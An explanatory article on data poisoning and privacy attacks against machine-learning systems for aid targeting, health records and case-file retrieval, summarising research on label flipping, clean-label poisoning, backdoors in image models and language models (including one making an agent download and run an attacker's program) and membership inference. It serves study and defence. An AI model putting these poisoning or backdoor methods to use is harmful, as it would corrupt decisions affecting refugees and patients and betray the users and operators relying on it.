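# Data poisoning and privacy attacks on machine-learning systems that manage sensitive information

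## What are these systems, and what can an attacker do to them?

Data poisoning and privacy attacks target machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of the examples so that the resulting program, called a model, behaves as the attacker wants. In a privacy attack, the attacker uses the finished model to find out something about the people in the examples. When those people are patients, benefit claimants or refugees, a wrong output can deprive them of food or treatment, and a disclosed record can put them in danger.

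Researchers call this field adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a common vocabulary for it, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues set out the current edition in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). They caution that widely used learning algorithms have no formal security proofs like those in modern cryptography. Most defences are used because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

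### Patients, case files and aid

A clinical model uses the records of past patients to make predictions about new ones. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) covers a recent type, trained on the coded entries in electronic health records rather than on doctors' free-text notes. Outsiders can prompt such a model and read its output, but they cannot look inside it. The output may include a real patient's private information, even after the hospital has removed identifying details to the standard the law requires.

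Other systems use a language model to answer questions from case files. A caseworker types a question, such as whether a family already has a referral for a disabled child. Software searches the files for relevant passages, and the model writes an answer from them. The searchable collection of files is called a retrieval store, and the model was not trained on it.

An aid registry is a database of people who may need help, and some agencies use a model to decide which of them will receive it. The usual technique is a proxy means test, which estimates a household's poverty from things staff can record, such as family size or possessions, because they cannot observe poverty directly. Collecting this information is expensive. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports a median cost of $13 per household surveyed, adjusted for purchasing power, and that the registries behind these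 tests cover a median of only 21% of a country's households.

In Lebanon, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the World Food Programme (WFP) avoided much of that cost by reusing records they already held. Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues (2020) built the model to direct more than $380 million a year in assistance to Syrian refugees, and describe it in *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*. The registry covered over 976,000 people in July 2018. It recorded each person's age, sex, education, date of arrival, district of origin in Syria and relationship to the head of the household. The registration interview also included questions about specific medical conditions and children's daily activities, which were so sensitive that the researchers could not publish their details.

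Similar scores have since been used to decide who keeps aid when money runs out. In 2024 WFP planned to cut a separate food programme for vulnerable Lebanese households from 58,501 households to 25,160. Baliki, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, evaluated the cut by splitting the households at random into four groups and applying a different selection method to each. Three of the methods were proxy means tests. According to Dunsch's summary, also titled *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, within six months the households that lost assistance had lower food consumption and lower mental well-being, and more often borrowed food or bought it on credit. The economic damage was greatest among the most vulnerable. A family that a corrupted model wrongly excluded could expect similar harm.

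These systems can also use data from outside a registry. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile phone data to target emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that its model scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of households. Two methods of choosing by area scored 0.64 and 0.59. The improvement is meaningful, but the model still makes many mistakes.

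### From registration to decision

For example, a widow with five children might register with UNHCR in Lebanon. An interviewer asks the questions and enters the answers in the database. The family has strong reasons to take part and to describe its situation fully, because registration makes it possible to receive aid and provides proof of identity, which can protect against arbitrary arrest or forced return. Staff later update the record by phone or in person.

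The next step is labelling. A label is the correct answer attached to a training example. Here, it is a household's monthly spending per person. The registry did not contain that figure, so survey teams collected it from a sample of 4,364 households in April and May 2018. The researchers then used identity numbers to match each survey to its registry record. If the widow's family was in the sample, its record gained a label, but most families' records never received one.

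Training is the search for a rule that turns the records into the labels. The rule in Lebanon was a weighted sum:

log(spending per person) = p₀ + p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₖxₖ + error

Each x is a fact about the household, such as the share of its members with a disability, and each p is the weight given to that fact. The computer looks for the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and surveyed spending. Squaring makes large errors count most. The method, called lasso regression, also caps the combined size of the weights, which forces many of them to zero and stops the model from fitting quirks of the households in the survey. The resulting list of weights is the model. A large neural network may have billions of weights instead of a few dozen, but training it also means adjusting them to reduce errors on examples.

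The agencies could then score every household in the registry. A household with predicted spending below $87 per person per month counted as severely vulnerable. At an average of 4.2 people per household, the registry held roughly 230,000 households, so each labelled record helped determine the scores of about 53 households.

The model made many mistakes without any attacker's help, so a deliberate error could be hard to notice. Altındağ and colleagues found that 30.9% of the households it selected were above the line, and that it missed 26.7% of the households below it. A short survey of every household would have lowered each figure by only about two percentage points.

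Training a language model involves an extra stage. Developers first train a general-purpose model on massive and varied data, then adapt it to particular jobs (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*). One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Suppose an agency fine-tuned a model on its case notes, including the widow's. Her notes would influence the model's weights, and deleting the original file would not undo that. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her notes, either from the beginning or from a copy saved before it was trained on them.

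Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The widow's file stays in the store, and software copies passages from it into the model's input when they are relevant to a question. If staff delete the file, later searches cannot find it, which makes retrieval easier to correct than fine-tuning. But each retrieval also gives the model actual text from the file.

Different people see different outputs from these systems. The widow learns only whether she will get assistance. A programme officer may see her predicted spending, and a caseworker who uses a language model reads a paragraph about her family.

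### Corrupting a model, questioning it, or stealing the database

An integrity violation, in NIST's terms, is an attack that forces a system to produce the outputs an attacker wants. Data poisoning is an integrity violation that happens during training. Someone who falsified enough of the spending figures in the Lebanese survey could shift the weights and so change the scores of families whose own records were untouched. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

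A family that understates its possessions to look poorer changes one input to a finished model and affects one score, which is closer to what Vassilev and colleagues call evasion than to poisoning. They also treat attacks on availability, which aim to make a system unusable, as a separate category. Poisoning can do this too if it badly reduces the model's overall accuracy. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

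Attacks on confidentiality target the data and leave the system's decisions unchanged. NIST groups them under "privacy compromise". Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information, such as a patient's diagnosis when the data come from a study of people with a rare disease. In Lebanon, the survey teams drew their sample from the UNHCR registry, so showing that a household's record was in the training data would also show that the family had registered as refugees.

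In attribute inference, an attacker who already knows some facts about a person uses the model to deduce another. A neighbour who knew the widow's family size and home district might try to learn whether one of her children has a disability. Training data extraction goes furthest, because it recovers text or records that the model memorised. It is mainly a danger with generative models, whose outputs can contain whole passages. NIST's list also includes property inference, which reveals facts about a whole training set, such as the share of people in it who belong to a certain group. This can endanger a persecuted minority even if no individual can be identified.

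A model can reveal its training data because training reduces its errors on those examples, so it usually fits them better than new records. Common patterns recur across thousands of records, but a large model may have to memorise an unusual record to fit it, because few others resemble it. A large language model can memorise far more than the Lebanese model, which has only a short list of capped weights.

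In an ordinary breach, someone steals a password, bribes an employee or exploits a software flaw, then copies the database without attacking a model. The thief gets exact records, all at once. An attacker who queries a model may need no more than a normal user's account, but often learns only a probability. Vassilev and colleagues leave breaches to older cybersecurity taxonomies, but securing a registry's database does not by itself protect against attacks on the model. Even when cryptography has kept the records hidden throughout training, people who query the finished model may still be able to extract information about them.

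In a system that uses retrieval, a user can sometimes get database rows or the text of a document by asking for them, even though the designer meant the system only to summarise them. The record can leak this way without anyone breaking into the store or the model having memorised anything. Attacks on integrity and confidentiality overlap, since an attacker can plant a backdoor in a generative model to make it leak data.

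### What the attacker has to work with

Most of these attacks require some access to the system or its data, and the kind of access largely determines which attacks are worth worrying about. The table applies NIST's categories to an aid agency that runs a scoring model and uses a language model for its case files. The confidence score in the fourth row is a number showing how strongly a model favours its answer. The predicted spending in the aid registry gives an attacker similar detail.

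| Access | Who might have it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing training data | A surveyed household, an interviewer, anyone who can edit records before training | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Changing the retrieval store | Anyone who can add or edit a case file | False answers, or hidden instructions that the language model follows |
| Querying the model and seeing only the decision | A family that learns whether it will get aid | Membership inference in its most restricted form |
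| Querying the model and seeing confidence scores | A programme officer, or an outside partner with an account | Stronger membership inference and attribute inference |
| Holding the weights | An analyst, a contractor, anyone with a copy of the model file | Unlimited private testing, and tampering if the altered copy goes into use |

The number of queries matters as much as their detail. A refugee family in Lebanon received one decision a year, about itself, which would reveal very little about the system. An employee who could enter invented households and see their scores might run thousands of variations in an afternoon.

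Apart from access, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful for testing a defence against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and relies on the same interface as everyone else. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. An attack on the Lebanese model by someone who had read about it would be gray-box, because Altındağ and colleagues published the method, the $87 threshold and a list of the variables they considered.

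Outsiders cannot check a formula they have never seen, and people who lose food aid may reasonably want to know why. Sharma, Rukundo and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risks and Realignments in Humanitarian Crisis Contexts*, found humanitarian organisations divided over how much to disclose. Some people wanted as much transparency as possible so that outsiders could find errors and bias, while others warned that too much would invite hacking or data poisoning. Secrecy offers weak protection when employees, contractors and partner agencies already know how the system works.

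Changing a model's weights is the most direct way to control its scores, and agencies do it legitimately. Before the Lebanese scores went into use, analysts set the weights for current assistance to zero by hand, so that families would not look better off merely because earlier aid had let them spend more. An attacker with the same access could change a different weight without poisoning any data.

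## How does corrupted training data change a model?

An attacker who can access only the training data controls a model's weights indirectly, by choosing examples that lead training to the weights they want. According to NIST, the earliest known attack of this kind dates to 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms.

An attacker's simplest aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers padded spam with many words from legitimate email and added it to the training data. The filter then began to block legitimate email as well. Someone who wants an aid programme to fail might use this kind of attack.

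Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen cases, such as one family's application, without affecting the rest. NIST also describes attacks on a whole subpopulation, which in a registry could mean every family from one district.

A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer to any input that contains a trigger, so the attacker does not have to choose the cases in advance. A corrupt official could plant a backdoor and sell the trigger, perhaps an unusual entry in one field of the form, to families who want to be selected.

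### The attacker's problem contains the agency's

One formulation covers all these aims. It has two levels, because the attacker has to plan around training that someone else will carry out:

choose P to maximise A(ŵ), where ŵ = argmin over w of L(C ∪ P, w)

C is the clean training data, P is the poison, and w is the model's weights. L is the loss, or total error on the training examples, and "argmin" means the weights that make L smallest. In the first half of the line, the attacker chooses P, and A measures how well the finished model serves the attacker. The second half is ordinary training, in which the agency fits its model to all the data it has without knowing that some of it is poison.

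Only the attacker's objective, A, changes from one aim to another. To lower accuracy overall, the attacker sets A to the model's error on ordinary cases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, define A for a targeted attack so that it is highest when the model gives a chosen wrong answer on one chosen case. For a backdoor, A can be the number of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer, minus a penalty for accuracy lost on ordinary inputs.

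### A cut-off that moves from 60 to 65

Suppose a registry holds 200 labelled households, each with a need score from 0 to 100. Survey teams found 100 of them eligible for aid, with a mean score of 80, and 100 ineligible, with a mean of 40. The model sets the cut-off halfway between the two means, at 60, and households that score above it receive aid.

An attacker now adds 20 invented households, each with a score of 100 and the label "ineligible". The ineligible group grows to 120 records, and its mean rises:

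(100 × 40 + 20 × 100) / 120 = 50

The new cut-off is (80 + 50) / 2 = 65. A household that scores 62 loses its aid, although its own record is unchanged and the agency's arithmetic is correct.

This example has both levels. The agency trains its model by taking two means, and each mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the records in its group. The attacker wants the highest possible cut-off, so the best invented score is the maximum, 100.

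An attacker who could not invent households might still change labels. Relabelling 20 eligible households with typical scores of 80 as ineligible would raise the cut-off to about 63.3, still enough to exclude the household at 62. If 20 labels were instead wrong by accident, ten in each direction and again among households with typical scores, the eligible mean would fall to 76, the ineligible mean would rise to 44, and the cut-off would stay at 60. Accidental errors can cancel out in this way, but an attacker chooses errors that all move the cut-off in the same direction.

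### Flipping labels, and improving on them

In label flipping, an attacker changes the labels of training examples. The attacker can do better by also adjusting the examples themselves, but with most models nobody can work out the best adjustment by hand. The poisoned data affects the attacker's objective only through the trained weights, so testing each candidate adjustment exactly requires retraining the model.

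*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes a practical way to craft a harmful training example for a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The method copies a genuine example and gives it the wrong label. It then calculates how the boundary would respond to a slight change in that example, makes the change that increases the error most, updates the model and repeats until the error stops rising.

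"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tested an attack that copies a training image, mislabels it, and then adjusts it to increase the model's errors. The models were trained to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, using 100 images. In the runs the paper illustrates, adding one adjusted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the rate with the unadjusted copy. In one run, a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually straightened until it looked more like a 1. The test assumed an attacker who knew all the training data, and results varied widely between runs because the training sets were so small. Even so, it showed that a carefully designed example can do much more damage than a random error.

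### Why a backdoor passes ordinary testing

An agency normally tests a model on records that it kept out of training. This test reveals a general loss of accuracy, but it can miss a backdoor, which has almost no effect on records without the trigger.

A weighted sum like the Lebanese model shows why. Suppose the registry has a yes/no field that is "no", recorded as 0, for nearly every household. The attacker adds records with "yes", recorded as 1, and very low spending, so training gives the field a large negative weight. For an ordinary household, the model multiplies that weight by zero, so the prediction barely changes. For a household with "yes" in the field, predicted spending drops sharply and the family qualifies for aid. Testing on records from the same poisoned collection would not reveal the attack, because any record with the trigger would also have the attacker's label, and the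 model's prediction would appear correct.

Researchers first demonstrated backdoor poisoning on images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added copies of training images with a small mark in the corner and gave them false labels. On handwritten digits, the backdoored network's error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the original network's, but the backdoored network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked images. They also trained a road-sign detector to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs if they had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The detector misclassified 90% to 94% of stop signs with stickers, depending on the sticker. When the researchers put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

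Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, close to the original 90%. A tester who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious, since for one of the stickers tested, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. An attacker who can only add records has less power than the one Gu and colleagues studied, who had full control of training, as a dishonest contractor might.

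Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared backdoors with label flipping when the attacker changes only the data. They took 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained three common models: logistic regression (which uses a weighted sum), a linear support vector machine, and a random forest (which combines the votes of 100 decision trees). To flip labels, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they put a small white square in the corner of the same share of images and labelled them all as one class.

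| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 5% flipped | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 5% backdoored | Backdoor success, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 83.00% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| MNIST, support vector machine | 84.00% | 81.25% | 79.05% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.00% | 94.80% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 77.95% | 82.30% | 96.67% |
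| Fashion-MNIST, support vector machine | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.65% | 76.15% | 99.28% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 84.35% | 84.55% | 99.22% |

Random flips clearly hurt the two simpler models but hardly affected the random forest. The backdoor worked on all three. Raising the backdoor's share of the training data to 20% made little difference to its success, and accuracy on clean data fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. The random forest was the most accurate model on clean data but was no safer from the backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the two attacks is far too large to be chance.

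There is similar evidence from tables, which are closer to registries than images are. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two pretrained models that make predictions from labelled example rows supplied with each question. They poisoned those rows rather than the training data. The task was to classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. With ten poisoned rows among 2,000, one model classified 95.9% of malicious records containing the trigger as harmless, and the other 99.7%. Flipping 10% of the labels left both models more than 99% accurate. At 20%, one fell to 88.2% on average while the other stayed at 98.9%. The fixed trigger was deliberately extreme, with the chosen fields set ten standard deviations above average, and a simple range check would catch such values in a registry.

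An attacker can also plant a backdoor without putting the trigger in the training data. In an attack called FLIP, the attacker changes only labels. The attacker first trains models on a backdoored copy of the data, then searches for label changes that would steer a new model, trained on the untouched images, towards the same result. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) reproduced FLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Changing 1,500 of 50,000 labels made the model put 99.7% of triggered images from one class into the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

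That trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. With a small patch in the corner, the same number of flips worked only 32.4% of the time, although FLIP's developers had reported 99.9%. The attack also requires access to the training images and enough computing power to train several models. Still, checking every input for tampering is not enough if someone else supplies the labels.

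### Poison with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds only examples whose labels a reviewer would agree with. A careful reviewer would reject a mislabelled example, such as an obviously rich household labelled "poor".

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how this can work. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses them to choose a class. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a particular photograph of a fish as a dog. They start with a photograph of a dog and search for a slightly altered version, p:

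p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target photograph of the fish, b is the original photograph of the dog, and f(x) is the list of features for an image x. The first term makes the poison's features resemble the fish's, and the second keeps the image looking like the original dog. β sets the balance between the two terms. A person who sees the result correctly labels it "dog".

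During training, the network has to put this image on the dog side of its boundary. The image's features are in the fish region, so the boundary turns to include it, and the nearby target, a fish photograph the attacker never alters, usually ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on a pretrained network, training only its last layer and keeping the rest fixed. They ran it 1,099 times, with a different target each time and one poison image per run, and it always succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The test favoured the attacker, who knew the network's weights. The last layer also had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit any single image, however odd.

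A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, let every layer change during training. The target was a photograph of a plane, and the poison was an altered photograph of a frog. One poison image was no longer enough, because the network changed how it computed features. This put the poison back among the other frogs, and the decision boundary barely moved. The attack needed about 50 poison images and succeeded up to 60% of the time. An agency that downloads a general model and trains only the last layer on its own data is therefore more vulnerable than one that retrains every layer.

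This kind of attacker can make fewer subtle changes to a registry than to an image. Someone can slightly change thousands of pixels without anyone noticing, but household size can change only by whole numbers. NIST notes that, with one exception, researchers had tested these targeted attacks only on images. In the 200-household example, an attacker who could add only truly ineligible households might add 20 that score 59, just below the cut-off. The cut-off would then rise to about 61.6, and the household at 62 would keep its aid.

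Nassiri and colleagues tested a similar restriction on real tables. Their attacker could choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model received, and picked those closest to the opposite class. Accuracy did not fall systematically, even when these made up 20% of the rows. Wrong labels and invented values are therefore the greater concern for tables, although this experiment measured general accuracy and did not target a particular record.

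### Some targets are much easier than others

Studies of targeted poisoning usually report an average success rate over randomly chosen targets, even though success can vary widely between targets. Xu and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and tried to make a model misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, with poison making up 1% of the training data and eight attempts per combination. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the combinations succeeded every time, and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of attempts.

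Researchers expected the images hardest to attack to be those that a clean model classifies reliably. To test this, they trained 100 clean models from different random starting points and checked each model's answer for each image after each of 40 passes through the data. An image's score was the share of those 4,000 answers that were correct. Among images of planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 highest-scoring images and 93.83% on the 50 lowest-scoring ones. The finished model's confidence was a poor substitute for this score. In one comparison, both groups of images had confidence above 99.8%, but attacks succeeded on 46.8% of one group and 90.5% of the other.

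Under the midpoint rule, some households are also easier to exclude than others, and the easiest are those just above the cut-off. If the attacker can add only records that score 100 with the label "ineligible", excluding the household at 62 takes eight records and excluding one at 70 takes 50. A household that scores more than 90 cannot be excluded, however many records the attacker adds, because the ineligible mean cannot exceed 100 and so the cut-off cannot exceed 90.

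An agency could use scores like these to decide which cases to review by hand, but they are not always reliable. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training images in each. In one test, attacks succeeded on 65.6% of attempts against the highest-scoring images and only 25% against the lowest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples per class, which made the models' answers erratic during training. Their attacker knew the clean training data and the model's design, and they note that attacks do far worse without that knowledge.

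### Changing which facts occur together

Poison can also distort a generative model, which produces new data that resemble its training set. This matters for sensitive records because organisations sometimes share synthetic data, made by such a model, in place of the real thing. (Poison can plant a backdoor in a language model too, with a phrase as the trigger.)

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs. For example, suppose a clinic has records for 1,000 patients, of whom 500 are women and 100 have diabetes, with the diabetic patients split evenly between women and men. An attacker alters the records so that 90 of the diabetic patients are women, but keeps the total numbers of women and diabetic patients the same. Anyone who checks one column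 at a time will find nothing wrong, but a model trained on these records will generate diabetic patients who are mostly women.

For two yes/no features, the attacker adds ε to the share of records with both features and to the share with neither, and subtracts ε from each of the two shares with only one, so the overall rate of each feature stays the same. Mohus and colleagues measured the correlation between features on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no correlation. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each combination of generator and features. In generated faces, the correlation between a slightly open mouth and lipstick rose from 0.131 to 0.483 with one generator, and from 0.018 to 0.201 with another. In images of food, the correlation between vanilla extract and baking soda rose from 0 to 0.275. The rate of each individual feature did not change significantly.

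The attack needs a lot of control over the data. Mohus and colleagues replaced 58% of the training images in their largest worked case, and when they varied the attacker's share of the data, the effect became statistically significant only above 10%. The attack was also less well hidden than the unchanged totals suggest. For one of the two generators, a standard measure of image quality differed significantly between clean and poisoned models trained on faces, though Mohus and colleagues argue that a real victim would have no clean model to compare with. Results were mixed for continuous features, such as the average amount of red in an image. The study leaves to future work tables of records, the form that most patient and aid data take.

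## How much poisoned data does an attack need, and who could insert it?

Many of the attacks described so far poisoned at least 1% of the training data. If every attack needed a fixed share, very large datasets would be hard to poison. A language model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 1% of that is 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length used in the experiment below.

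### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers must poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used the usual amount of text for every size, about 20 tokens per weight, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions and ran every combination three times.

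The researchers tried to insert a backdoor that makes models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

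The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but both learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents.

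A second backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, showed the same pattern. The researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

Fine-tuning took fewer examples still. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. This formula fitted their results closely:

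success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number poisoned. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and only about 34 when n is 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide outside the range tested. Customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI without seeing its weights. On that model, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, again at dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000.

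Further training on clean data weakened these backdoors. The German backdoor in the 6.9-billion-weight model faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed in. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. About 100 corrective examples cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, the direct opposite of the planted behaviour. A defender who does not know what the attacker planted cannot choose corrections so well.

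### Harder behaviours need more

The models in the 250-document result learned to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that an attacker could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour in a leading model, which would also be much larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained.

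*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of a harder behaviour. The researchers tried to make an agent (a model that runs commands on its user's computer) download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, which works out at roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. The trigger in that case was a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request. With a rare string as the trigger, the same measure was 10.5%.

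When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, ten times the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single training run. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The result suggests that 250 poisoned documents are not enough for every backdoor.

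Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% at 600 million weights to 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for an attack that made a model favour one company over a rival without any trigger. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model, at 1.3 billion weights, chose the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning to follow instructions, the gap fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Neither study used models close to the size of today's leading ones, so how size affects persistence is still an open question.

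### When the share still matters

Much of the difference probably depends on whether clean data contradicts the poison. In the backdoored weighted sum, the trigger field is 0 in nearly every clean record, so even a large number of clean records provides almost no evidence about the field's weight, and a few poisoned records can determine it.

An attack without a trigger needs more poisoned records when there is more clean data. In the 200-household example, 20 invented records moved the cut-off from 60 to 65. If the registry held 20,000 labelled households with the same averages, those 20 records would move it only to 60.06, and the attacker would need 2,000 to reach 65.

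General damage to language models also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × sᵃ

where s is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore gains little from the 250-document result.

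### False medical facts

Medical misinformation falls between these cases. It needs no trigger, and accurate text on the same subject may contradict it, but the attacker can pick a narrow subject. In the main experiment, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), researchers replaced part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with false medical articles they had generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Generating 50,000 articles cost them less than $100.

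Researchers first trained models with 1.3 billion weights on data that was 0.5% or 1% poisoned, then tried much smaller amounts. In the smallest attack, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful at this level, and over 10% with ten times as much poisoned data. The effect is modest and much less reliable than a backdoor that works nearly every time, but it can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

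The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, which include multiple-choice questions from licensing and entrance exams. A hospital that chose a model by these scores would therefore have missed the harm, which the researchers found by reading hundreds of passages that the models wrote about the poisoned subjects.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-weight model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. If the finding of Souly and colleagues applied here, about 2,000 articles would be enough. Nobody has tested either figure at that size, but the larger one may be closer because misinformation has no trigger.

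The same study also tested a check on the model's answers that uses a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 accepted relationships between 21,706 medical concepts. GPT-4 breaks an answer into short claims, such as "drug X treats disease Y", and software flags any claim that has no match in the graph. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one flagged passage in five was harmless.

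*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* compared two graphs. One, built from a large US collection of medical vocabularies, contained only about 11% of the true relationships tested, so the method depends on a good graph. It also works only for general knowledge, because no public database can confirm that a particular child in an agency's case files has a referral.

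### Does health-care AI fall to 100 to 500 samples?

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI regardless of dataset size, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. The paper includes no new attack experiments.

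Most of the experiments behind those numbers did not involve health care. The language-model studies used standard language datasets, and the image-model studies used mostly general photographs. Some of the citations also match the claims poorly. Abtahi and colleagues cite *BadNets* for the statement that image models need 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether they train on 10,000 images or a million, but that paper's experiments used handwritten digits and road signs. They also cite a 2018 paper for vision transformers, a type of image model introduced in 2020. The range is plausible for a simple backdoor, given what Souly and colleagues found, but it was not measured on hospital systems.

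The paper then describes eight hypothetical attacks on a radiology model, a clinical language model, an operating-room scheduler, a pathology model shared between hospitals, the automatic transcription of medical visits, organ allocation, crisis triage and a commercial base model. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in five of these as medium and in three as low. They reserve a high rating for attacks directly supported by studies relevant to health care.

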